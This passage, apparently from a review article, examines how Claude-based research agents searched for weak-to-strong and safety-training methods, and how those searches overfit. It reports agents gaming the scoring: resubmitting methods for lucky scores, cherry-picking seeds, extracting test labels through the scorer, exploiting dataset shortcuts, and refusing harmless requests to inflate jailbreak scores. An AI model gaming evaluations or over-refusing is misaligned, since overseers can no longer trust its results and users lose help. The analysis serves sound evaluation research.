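The team without directions had settled quickly on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix at each point in the search:

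H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine different families would give an entropy of 3.17 bits. If six of them moved to self-training and the other three stayed in separate families, entropy would drop to 1.45 bits. It would be zero if all nine worked on the same family. Entropy collapsed early in the undirected team but stayed higher in the directed one.

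Sharing may contribute to this convergence, since every agent can read about the others' successes. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies a related problem in groups of agents that write research proposals, and treats each proposal as a product of the group's shared history instead of an independent sample. The same dependence weakens the statistics in the April experiment, because nine agents who read one another's findings are not nine separate trials, and each condition had only one team.

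In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with more teams and got a different result. They used teams of five agents to make a small model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Some teams started with no human idea, some with one idea that all five agents shared, and some with a different idea for each agent. They did seven runs of each type.

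The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, although the differences were within the margin of error. Five separate ideas made the early search more varied than one shared idea did, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the search entropy was near 0.4 bits for all three types of team. Across the ten problems in the wider study, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the variety of ideas and the improvement in scores.

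Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. The follow-up used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and its agents began by reading a shared literature survey. They also received detailed human proposals, which they had to implement faithfully before trying anything else, while the April agents received only a hint. The follow-up's seven runs per condition are stronger evidence than one, but they involved a different kind of guidance, so it is still unclear whether vague directions reliably help.

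Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising.

### Observations from development

While building the system, Wen and colleagues also tried other ways of organising the work. They say the patterns they found were consistent across many development runs, but they did not validate them at full scale.

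Agents given a fixed workflow did worse than agents given none. In one version, every agent had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick check and then run the full training, in that order. Agents had to commit to the full training even when an idea depended on an assumption they could have tested with little compute. Agents without a set procedure usually tested the assumption first.

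The follow-up suggests that some structure does little harm. Its agents had to write a short paper about each method and get their code approved before training, and they still improved on all ten problems. Chen and colleagues did not run a version without these steps, so the agents might have done better with more freedom.

Preparing a large pool of specific ideas in advance also led to much worse results. Claude's suggestions clustered around a few approaches, again including self-training. Many of the suggestions sounded reasonable but did not work. An agent that develops its ideas as it goes can drop a bad one after the first negative result.

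Wen and colleagues also compared their agents with evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and modifies ideas according to their PGR. Such a program can keep the search varied, but it uses only the score. If training fails because the learning rate is too high, the program may discard a good idea, while an agent can find the cause in the training logs and test the idea again.

Copying every finding into each agent's sandbox worked better than having agents query a remote database, because they tended to search by keyword and so found only what they already knew to look for. In the follow-up, agents achieved 23.3 per cent of the possible improvement on one problem with the shared forum and 17.1 per cent without it, but each setup was run only once.

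## How a search overfits labels it never sees

Each score the agents received in the April experiment carried a little information about the hidden gold labels. On a test set of 2,000 yes-or-no items, for example, a method can get anywhere from 0 to 2,000 right, so its score carries at most 11 bits of information, while the labels amount to 2,000 bits. An agent that keeps the high-scoring methods and builds its next methods on them accumulates this information in its choice of methods.

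A search overfits when choosing methods by score produces one that does better on the data used in the search than it would on other data. Ordinary overfitting happens within a single training run, when a model learns accidental features of its training examples, and testing the model on separate examples reveals the problem. A search can overfit even if no model trains on the test set, because the test scores guide the choice of method.

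Cheating is different again because it breaks the rules of the task, though it can closely resemble behaviour the rules allow. In the follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and found cheating in 2.4 per cent of them. One form was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that random variation in the scoring would give a better result. An agent that trains one method with 20 random seeds and submits every result gets much the same benefit without resubmitting anything.

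Wen and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly picked the seed with the best score and used that model to train the next generation. They also report that agents obtained some of the test labels through the scorer.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent tries k methods that are all equally good, and each score has an independent, roughly normal error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score exceeds the methods' true performance by at most:

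σ√(2 ln k)

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their results, where the agents' best score on a problem was the highest of about 150 scored methods. The table uses σ = 0.045, the standard error of PGR for 2,000 test items and a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling.

| Equally good methods tried | Expected excess in PGR | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
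| 150 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

An excess of 0.12 is enough to change the ranking of methods with similar scores. EM posterior scored 0.78 and overlap density 0.75, so either could be the better method. But selection alone can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. That difference is more than 16 times σ, and by the formula an agent would have to try more than 10⁵⁸ equally good methods to get it by luck.

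This conclusion depends on the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If the gap were only 5 points, σ would be 0.18, and the formula would allow the same rise after about 4,700 tries. The gap between Wen and colleagues' two models was substantial, so a small gap is unlikely to be the explanation.

The excess is also smaller when the methods share a test set. An unusually easy set of items raises every score, which doesn't help any one method win. If the errors of any two methods have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would reduce it from 0.12 to 0.06.

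In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) saw such correlations in a machine learning contest on the website Kaggle. The scores of the top 50 submissions rose and fell together across different samples of the test data, apparently because related models failed on roughly the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) generalizes this argument and gives guarantees that become tighter the more the competing models agree.

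Selection does less harm in practice than the formula might suggest. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for training settings, which also choose by validation score. In about 60 per cent of runs, it found no sign that the search had passed over better settings for ones that merely scored higher on validation.

### Learning from earlier scores

The formula for selection assumes that all the methods were fixed before any were scored, but a research agent designs each new method after seeing how the earlier ones did. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) draws the same contrast between an experimenter who evaluates a batch of finished models together and one who tests each model before designing the next.

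Blum and Hardt show how much this can matter, using the example of an analyst who knows nothing about the task. The analyst submits many sets of random answers to a yes-or-no test, keeps every set that scores above half, and takes a majority vote of them. Each kept set does slightly better than chance on these particular items, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

With 2,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the vote would score about 65 per cent, while the best single set would score about 54 per cent. On new items, the vote would score 50 per cent. Blum and Hardt simulated the procedure with 4,000 items on a public leaderboard and 8,000 held back. The leaderboard score became strongly inflated, while accuracy on the held-back items stayed near 50 per cent.

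The table shows how far a reported score can be from the true score after k submissions on n test items. The last column leaves out constant factors, so it is useful only for comparing rows.

| Arrangement | Error grows as | k = 1,000, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All methods fixed in advance | √(ln k / n) | 0.06 |
| Adaptive methods, scores released by the Ladder rule | (ln k / n)^(1/3) | 0.15 |
| Adaptive methods, every score released (worst case) | √(k / n) | 0.71 |

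Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider how many test items an analyst needs. The number grows only with the logarithm of k when k methods are fixed in advance, but in proportion to k when the analyst chooses methods based on the exact scores of earlier ones. Adding carefully chosen random noise to each score reduces this growth to roughly the square root of k. If the analyst instead adapts in only r rounds, the number needed is about r times that for a fixed list.

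The Ladder rule limits how often a submission produces new information:

1. The scorer compares the new submission with the best score released so far.
2. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the scorer releases it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the scorer repeats the old best score.

With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 70, a submission that scores 70.4 gets the reply 70, and one that scores 71.6 gets its score rounded to 72. An agent that gains 0.4 points from a lucky seed therefore doesn't learn that its score rose. Blum and Hardt also give a version with no preset margin, which uses one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

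The rule works because it limits how many different sequences of feedback the search could receive. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out that if all the feedback fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b such sequences. The search must therefore end with one of at most 2^b methods, and a large enough test set will probably give accurate scores for all of them.

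Their own remedy, Thresholdout, suits weak-to-strong training less well. It checks whether a result on the training data also holds on the test data, and usually reports only that it does. An agent without gold labels for its training data can't supply the training result.

### What happened on real leaderboards

Severe overfitting is theoretically possible after a few thousand submissions, but researchers who looked for it on heavily used test sets found little. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

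"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" separates three possible causes of a drop in accuracy on a new test set: adaptation to the old test items, a difference between the old and new data, and sampling error. If adaptation were the main cause, later models should have gained less on the new sets than on the old ones, because researchers had had more years to tune them to the old items. Instead, each percentage point gained on the original set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models stayed in almost the same order. The drop probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder.

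Kaggle offers a cleaner test, because it randomly divides each competition's test data into a public part, which determines the scores that entrants see, and a private part, which determines the winner. Dwork and colleagues cited differences between the public and private scores as clear evidence of overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) later compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found that they typically differed by less than 1 percentage point of accuracy, even among the best submissions. The few large differences came from competitions with unusual data, such as a public test set of 90 items or recordings from only seven people.

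Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation. If entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous one, they are in effect applying the Ladder rule themselves.

Research agents may overfit more than Kaggle entrants do. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and entrants know that a private score will decide the result, so they gain nothing from an inflated public score. Wen and colleagues' agents had unlimited submissions and a single score to raise. The test items also had only two possible answers, which makes overfitting easier than on a task with many classes.

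### Tests with research agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested for this kind of overfitting in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, including one for reward modelling, with up to several hundred attempts on each. The agents saw only a validation score for each model, while the researchers also measured performance on a holdout set. The two scores stayed close throughout the search on all eight datasets.

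The researchers then asked how much information a successful method contained. They compressed each method into a prompt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the prompt to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation set. The new agent came within 5 per cent of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. In another test, they replaced the numerical score with a single bit that showed only whether a model had beaten the previous best. The agents' final models were as good as they had been with numerical scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

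The same agents could overfit badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. Of 102 models, 38 scored more than 10 per cent better on validation data than on the holdout set. Fresh agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce any of those 38 results.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) attributes some apparent overfitting to noise. Earlier researchers had found that agents' solutions got worse on test data during long searches. *AIRA2* reproduced the problem in Kaggle competitions when agents measured their own progress on data splits that could change between attempts. A lucky split could make a poor solution look good and misdirect the search.

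The decline disappeared when Hambardzumyan and colleagues used one fixed set of hidden labels for every attempt. After 72 hours, the agents' average leaderboard percentile was 76.0, compared with 56.3 when they scored themselves. Choosing the final solution on unseen data instead of the search data made little difference, but the researchers warn that true overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

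Wen and colleagues also hid the labels and used the same test sets throughout, so these studies suggest that their agents may not have overfitted much to individual test items. But both studies took their search data and final test data from the same source. A trick that works on everything from that source would also score well on the final test data. It could also pass the compression test, since an instruction such as "choose the most common answer" takes only a few tokens.

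### Shortcuts in the maths and coding testbeds

Wen and colleagues' agents found tricks of this kind. In the maths testbed, an agent discovered that the most frequent answer to each problem was often right. If five of the eight proposed answers to a problem are 12, an agent can mark 12 as correct and the rest as wrong without solving the problem or looking at a weak label.

Choosing the most common answer is a reasonable way to solve maths problems, since independent attempts are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the same wrong one. But it is seriously flawed as an oversight method because it fails when most attempts share a mistake, and shared mistakes are the hardest for people to notice.

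Wen and colleagues collected programs for the coding testbed from several language models so that no one model's style would dominate the data. This precaution made the shortcut possible. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them and which groups contained more correct ones.

In an invented example, half the programs come from a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, and half from one that is right 25 per cent of the time. A method that approves everything from the better model and rejects everything from the other is 75 per cent accurate without checking what any program does. With a supervisor at 60 per cent and a ceiling at 80, that is a PGR of 0.75. Balancing the labels at each level of difficulty doesn't prevent this shortcut.

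Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them. This bypasses both the weak supervisor and the strong student, so the resulting score doesn't measure weak-to-strong training. Testing is still a good way to check code, and a human supervisor might well do the same.

The second test split in each testbed should have exposed these shortcuts but didn't. Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on that split.

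The likely reason is that the researchers built both splits the same way, using different problems. If the same models wrote the proposed solutions for both splits, each model's coding style would be recognisable in both. The most frequent answer can also be right for both easy and hard problems. An out-of-distribution test reveals a shortcut only if the pattern it relies on doesn't hold in the new data.

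The chat data was harder to exploit with such tricks. Its second split came from different collections of comparisons, so a shortcut would have to work across several of them. The five chat methods that Wen and colleagues describe also train the strong model on weak labels or corrected versions of them, so none simply bypasses the task as the maths and coding shortcuts did. The methods could still exploit a regularity in the data indirectly. For example, if raters in all the collections tended to prefer longer replies, the strong model could learn that preference from the weak labels and score well on both splits.

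### The status of the 0.97 figure

Wen and colleagues call the chat test data held-out, which is true in the sense that no model trained on its gold labels. But the agents also used it as their validation set, so 0.97 is a score the search optimized rather than a held-out score. The same is true of the scores from 0.62 to 0.93 for the five methods they describe.

The drop from the search score to a held-out score depends on the kind of overfitting. If the agents overfitted about as much as Kaggle entrants, the drop would be under 1 percentage point of accuracy, or under 0.05 of PGR if the performance gap is 20 points. In the worst case, adaptation to the test items could account for most of the gain, although nothing like that happened when Bertran and colleagues' agents saw only scores. If the method relies on a regularity in the data, the drop can't be estimated from the search score, because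 the method would do equally well on any new items that shared the regularity.

The human baseline of 0.23 may be slightly inflated too, if the two researchers tuned their methods on the same test data.

### Limits on submissions

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could submit suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of searching. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks.

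Limiting the number of submissions does little to reduce the excess from selecting the top score, because that excess grows slowly with the number of tries. Cutting the number of equally good methods from 150 to 10 reduces the expected excess only from 0.12 to 0.07. Limits are more effective against adaptation to individual test items. In the worst case, the error from adaptation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so cutting submissions from 1,000 to 10 makes it ten times smaller.

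A limit on submissions does almost nothing to prevent shortcuts. An agent can count answers or group programs from the unlabelled data before it submits anything. If there are two groups of programs, one submission may be enough to show which is better.

A strict limit on submissions would also make the search much less productive. Ten submissions in 800 agent-hours is one every 80 agent-hours, so most of the agents' ideas would never receive a score.

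Releasing less information with each submission may have smaller drawbacks. Bertran and colleagues' one-bit version of the Ladder allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. At most about 14 million sequences of replies can lead to the seventh improvement. With so few sequences and 5,000 test items, the measured accuracy is guaranteed, with 95 per cent confidence, to be within 4.7 points of the truth. An error of 4.7 points would still be 0.24 of PGR with a 20-point gap, but the actual differences in their experiments were between 0 and 1.9 points.

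Such a rule would make seed picking much less rewarding, especially if improvements had to exceed a margin. It would not stop shortcuts, because a shortcut can raise accuracy by many points at once and so count as a clear improvement. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks their agents used. They tried to fix their testbeds as they discovered each trick, but the agents kept finding new ones. They concluded that researchers should test the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

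## Where the discovered methods worked and where they failed

Wen and colleagues kept the maths and coding testbeds for this purpose. They took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied each one to both testbeds, where it trained a new student on new weak labels. They could retune a method's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) but could not add or remove any of its parts. Anthropic describes the two as the agents' highest-scoring methods and gives these PGRs:

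| Method found on chat data | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Below zero |

The best method did almost as well on maths as on chat. On coding, it recovered half as much of the performance gap as on maths, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method left the student model less accurate than its supervisor on coding.

These scores have an advantage over scores from a search on the maths and coding data itself, because the two methods came from the chat search and so were not selected for exploiting the shortcuts that agents found in that data.

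The retuning makes the result harder to interpret because neither account explains how the researchers chose the new hyperparameters. If they chose them by comparing PGRs on the new testbeds, they used gold labels to tune the methods. The supervisor and student were also the same two Qwen models as in the search, so the test covers new tasks but not new model pairs.

### Dependence on zero-shot answers

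Wen and colleagues say the second-best method failed on coding because it relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on coding than on maths.

Suppose that on both tasks the supervisor is 60 per cent accurate and the ceiling is 80 per cent, and that a method produces students about as accurate as the zero-shot answers. If those answers are 75 per cent accurate on maths, the PGR is 0.75. If they are 55 per cent accurate on coding, it is −0.25. The coding student would have done better by copying its supervisor, but the method can't detect this without gold labels.

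People overseeing a model on a task with no known answers would have the same difficulty. They could see how confident the model was in its zero-shot answers, but not how often those answers were right.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Another test changed the model, the data and the training system at once. Wen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training infrastructure to apply EM posterior to a dataset of chat comparisons. Their best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

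EM posterior relies on the strong model's preference between two replies to decide when to overrule a weak label. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. In the earlier example of the letter of complaint, the strong model's preference for the first reply lowered the training label from 0.69 to 0.31. If the strong model had had no preference, the prior would have been 50 per cent:

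P(second is better) = (0.50 × 0.60) / (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.45) = 0.30 / 0.525 ≈ 0.57

The student would still have trained on the wrong answer. When most priors are close to 50 per cent, the method does little more than make the weak labels less confident.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew. They only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it gave to longer continuations, might produce stronger preferences, but nobody has reported trying either.

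Accounts of the production trial differ on which method was tested. The technical post by Wen and colleagues identifies it as EM posterior, which scored 0.78 in the search, and calls it one of the top-performing ideas. Anthropic's news post says the researchers tried the agents' most effective method. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated this claim and reported that the effect had vanished in production. The technical post is probably right, because its explanation of the failure fits how EM posterior works. If so, there is no published production trial of the method that scored 0.94 on maths.

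Three of the four transfers to maths and coding succeeded, but this is very little evidence. Even with four independent tests, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. These tests were not independent, because they involved only two methods, two datasets and one model pair.

The production trial tested one method with one way of asking for preferences, and it can't rule out a small real gain. Neither account gives the supervisor's and ceiling's scores, so readers can't convert the 0.5 points into a PGR. Wen and colleagues also warn that methods found on small models may not work on large ones, and that the reverse can happen. For example, a method that needs good zero-shot answers might fail on a small model but work on a large one.

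### Ten safety problems

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 follow-up tested transfer much more thoroughly, but on a different task. Its agents trained small open models to reduce one of ten problems, such as deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks or the invention of unsupported claims, and tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks for that problem. They were not looking for weak-to-strong methods, so the experiments had no weak supervisor and no PGR.

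For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

The agents saw the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 55 per cent but the geometric mean is 32 per cent. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others.

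According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. Chen and colleagues caution that their best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Their benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each, so a score of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

They therefore also tested the methods on a concealed benchmark, in simulated conversations and on larger models. None of these tests counted toward the agents' scores.

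### Concealed benchmarks, audits and larger models

For each problem, the researchers kept one benchmark secret from the agents. The table shows four of these benchmarks, and the full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, lists all ten.

| Problem | Benchmarks the agents optimized | Concealed benchmark | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | The model uses tools |
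| Making unsupported claims | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | New dataset, about summaries |
| Violating privacy | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench | A different regulation |
| Seeking power | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | New games |

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the concealed benchmark for all ten problems. If the methods had been as likely to hurt as to help, this would have happened about one time in a thousand. The gains were therefore not confined to the benchmarks the agents optimized for. But an untrained model is a weak baseline, so the result does not show that the agents' methods transfer better than existing ones.

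The concealed benchmarks also varied in how much they differed from the ones the agents optimized. For power seeking, the concealed test used new games from a benchmark the agents had optimized. The researchers deliberately chose concealed benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the others. For deception, that mechanism was a model lying under pressure, so they excluded tests in which someone instructs the model to lie. A method could therefore do well on the concealed benchmarks without helping against other forms of the same problem.

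The conversations came from Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the model that invented the scenarios and the judge. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the agents' methods beat the untrained model on almost every problem.

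The researchers reran each method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the improvement persisted on the hidden benchmarks. In the audits, the trained models were at least as safe as the untrained ones.

The audits are the cleanest of these tests because nobody used their results to choose a method. For both the audits and the larger models, the researchers chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. This made the benchmark a validation set, although the resulting bias in its scores is probably small because there were only a few candidates.

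These experiments measure two kinds of transfer. On the concealed benchmarks and in the audits, the researchers gave new questions to a model already trained with one of the methods. On the larger models, they repeated the training, much as Wen and colleagues had trained new students for maths and coding. The larger-model results therefore better indicate whether a training procedure transfers, although they don't measure learning from a weak supervisor.

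The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic's summary says that the methods improved the target benchmarks without degrading the models' capabilities, but the full paper reports that scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the study's check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

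### Searching on a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimize only one benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. Its winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the benchmark used in the search, but −11.9 and 2.0 per cent on two held-out benchmarks.

The test was repeated on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents. Each team optimized for a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods.

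| Benchmark optimized | Share of gap closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers then evaluated each team's winner on three other scores. The average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams, with one score rising and two falling.

One of the three scores in that average was the share of harmless requests the model answered, according to a figure caption in the blog version of the study. A method could make the model refuse more jailbreaks and also more harmless requests, and the two changes would partly cancel out in the average. But this cannot explain the whole result, because two scores fell, and at least one of them must have been a jailbreak benchmark.

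A model can easily do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On StrongREJECT, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95.2 per cent of the gap on average, while the methods they accepted closed 43.1 per cent. One rejected model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimize as many benchmarks as possible. Their ablation covered only two of the ten problems, and how well a method transferred depended on the benchmark in a way they say is hard to predict. The result is still a reason for caution about the April methods, which also came from a search on one task. However, that task drew on several collections of chat comparisons, so it was broader than a single benchmark, and the best method did transfer to maths.

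### Search rank and audit results

Even with several benchmarks, a higher search score did not always mean a safer model. For two problems, Chen and colleagues ranked every method that had a positive score and passed the capability check. They then audited four methods from different points in the ranking, using 100 conversations for each and ratings where lower means safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
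|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The median methods were about as safe as the top-ranked methods. On prompt injection, the median method was 5.3 points better than the lowest-ranked one, and the top method was only 0.4 points better than the median. (The paper reports a 6.2-point gain for the median because it measures from the untrained model.) On deception, the lowest-ranked method left the model worse than it was before training.

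One would expect this if the last part of a search mostly exploits features of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues give other possible explanations. Small models may be unable to become much safer with half an hour of training, or returns may continue but diminish. Four methods for each of two problems are too few to decide between these explanations.

### Searches run directly on larger models

A developer could avoid having to transfer methods between models by running the search on the model it wants to improve. Wen and colleagues suggest that methods found on small models might do worse than methods that agents would find directly on large ones.

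Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours on the task and tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit result, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

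The Opus result is much better than the Sonnet 4 result, but the two experiments tested different things. The Opus search did not use methods found on smaller models, so it does not show that such methods transfer. The agent also optimized directly for the Petri audit score, so the 65 per cent does not show how well its method would do on a test it had not optimized for. The audit covered only ten problems, while the released model's training had to address many others.

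Two week-long searches on open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, also improved all ten measured behaviours. The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Agents again found that refusing more was an easy way to score well. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted solution scored 21.6 out of 100, while one the researchers rejected for refusing too much scored 48.0.

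Searching for weak-to-strong methods on the target model would avoid transferring them between models, but the search would still need tasks with gold labels.

### Independent reruns and related experiments

Wen and colleagues released their environment, datasets and baselines, so other researchers can repeat the search or test methods on new model pairs. No other group appears to have published a rerun, so all the published PGRs for the agents' methods come from the team that ran the original search. The August study shares two authors with the April one and did not use the weak-to-strong environment, so it is not an independent check.

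Independent groups have had mixed results with other kinds of training methods found by agents. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system in which agents develop parts of a training algorithm, such as its loss function, on some datasets. The system creates the test on other datasets only after the agent has finished. The algorithms often did worse on these hidden datasets than on the ones used to develop them.

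None of the five earlier benchmark suites that Goldie and colleagues examined had such a test, which helps explain why evidence on transfer is scarce. Goldie and colleagues also tuned the agents' instructions. They found that instructions developed on a wider range of tasks worked better, even in areas of machine learning not used in the tuning. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on single benchmarks.

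*RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a more detailed test, in which researchers evolved reinforcement learning programs on individual simulated-robot tasks and tried them on others. Programs that scaled a setting to the length of the training run could adapt to a new task, while fixed numbers could be wrong for tasks with larger or smaller rewards. The researchers tested only one program from each original task, so they cannot tell the effect of the task from the luck of one search.

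The most encouraging result comes from a different group, in *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Their agents looked for ways to make small language models more efficient, training each attempt for ten minutes. The researchers then gave the resulting ideas to a new search and trained the model it produced for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for a reference model trained with the same computation. On unseen text, it scored 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the reference model, an improvement of about 2 per cent.

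The new search could select, combine and modify the earlier ideas, so this tested whether those ideas were useful starting points. Wen and colleagues ran a stricter test when they applied their methods to maths and coding, because they could change only the hyperparameters.

Other researchers have not run such tests. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also describes a system that generates and tests research ideas, acknowledges that its best-performing ideas at small scale may not transfer to larger scales or other datasets.

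## Holding out whole datasets, model families and task types

Wen and colleagues advise anyone repeating their search to give the agents several datasets and domains, and to test the resulting methods on entirely new ones. But a test on new data can still reuse other parts of the search. Their own maths and coding tests, for example, used new tasks but the same two models.

### Seven levels of hold-out

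Researchers can hold out anything from individual test items to all models above a certain size. Each choice reveals some kinds of overfitting but not others.

| Held-out unit | Overfitting it exposes | Overfitting it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Items from the same data | Adaptation to particular test items; lucky seeds | Any regularity of the dataset |
| Shifted split of the same testbed | Patterns that fail on harder or differently sourced items | Shortcuts that the construction of the testbed put into both splits |
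| Whole dataset | Quirks of one group of raters or one source of questions | Features common to the whole task type |
| Task type | Reliance on a skill the student has only for some tasks | Dependence on the model pair |
| Model pair | Settings that suit one supervisor's errors or one student | Traits common to a model family |
| Model family | Dependence on one developer's training data and methods | Traits common to all models of that size |
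| Model scale | Tricks that work only on small students | Changes that appear only in still larger models |

It is often hard to tell whether held-out data is really new at a given level. Suppose a maths testbed has eight proposed answers to each problem. If the experimenter splits the answers at random, almost every problem will have answers on both sides of the split, so the held-out answers will mostly be to familiar problems. To avoid this, the experimenter has to keep all the answers to a problem on the same side.

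A shifted split can leak in a similar way. Rotated MNIST tests whether an image classifier trained on handwritten digits at some angles can read them at a new one. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so the classifier has already seen each test digit at other angles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) regards this as leaking test data and uses different digits for each angle.

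Datasets with different names may come from the same source. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique for data in which one class is rare. The papers it covers used 775 datasets, but many were versions or splits of one another, and grouping them by source left 491. In the April experiment, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 would probably count as one source.

What counts as a separate task type is a matter of judgement. Maths verification and coding verification could count as one task type or two, since both involve judging whether a proposed solution is correct. All three of the April testbeds also have two possible answers per item, so a method that depends on there being two answers would pass on all of them.

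A result for one student model may not hold for another, even when the two are almost identical. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one had trained on 3,896 billion tokens, and the later one on 5 billion more, from the start of a new training phase. The researchers then trained both by reinforcement learning on identical sets of answers, with identical random rewards. When trained on answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 percentage points and the earlier one 0.6. When trained on answers written by the later checkpoint, they gained 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively.

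The effect of random rewards also differs between model families. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of maths problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B also improved greatly when rewarded for incorrect answers, while a Llama and an OLMo-2 model did not. An experimenter who used only Qwen models could have concluded that the correctness of rewards hardly matters.

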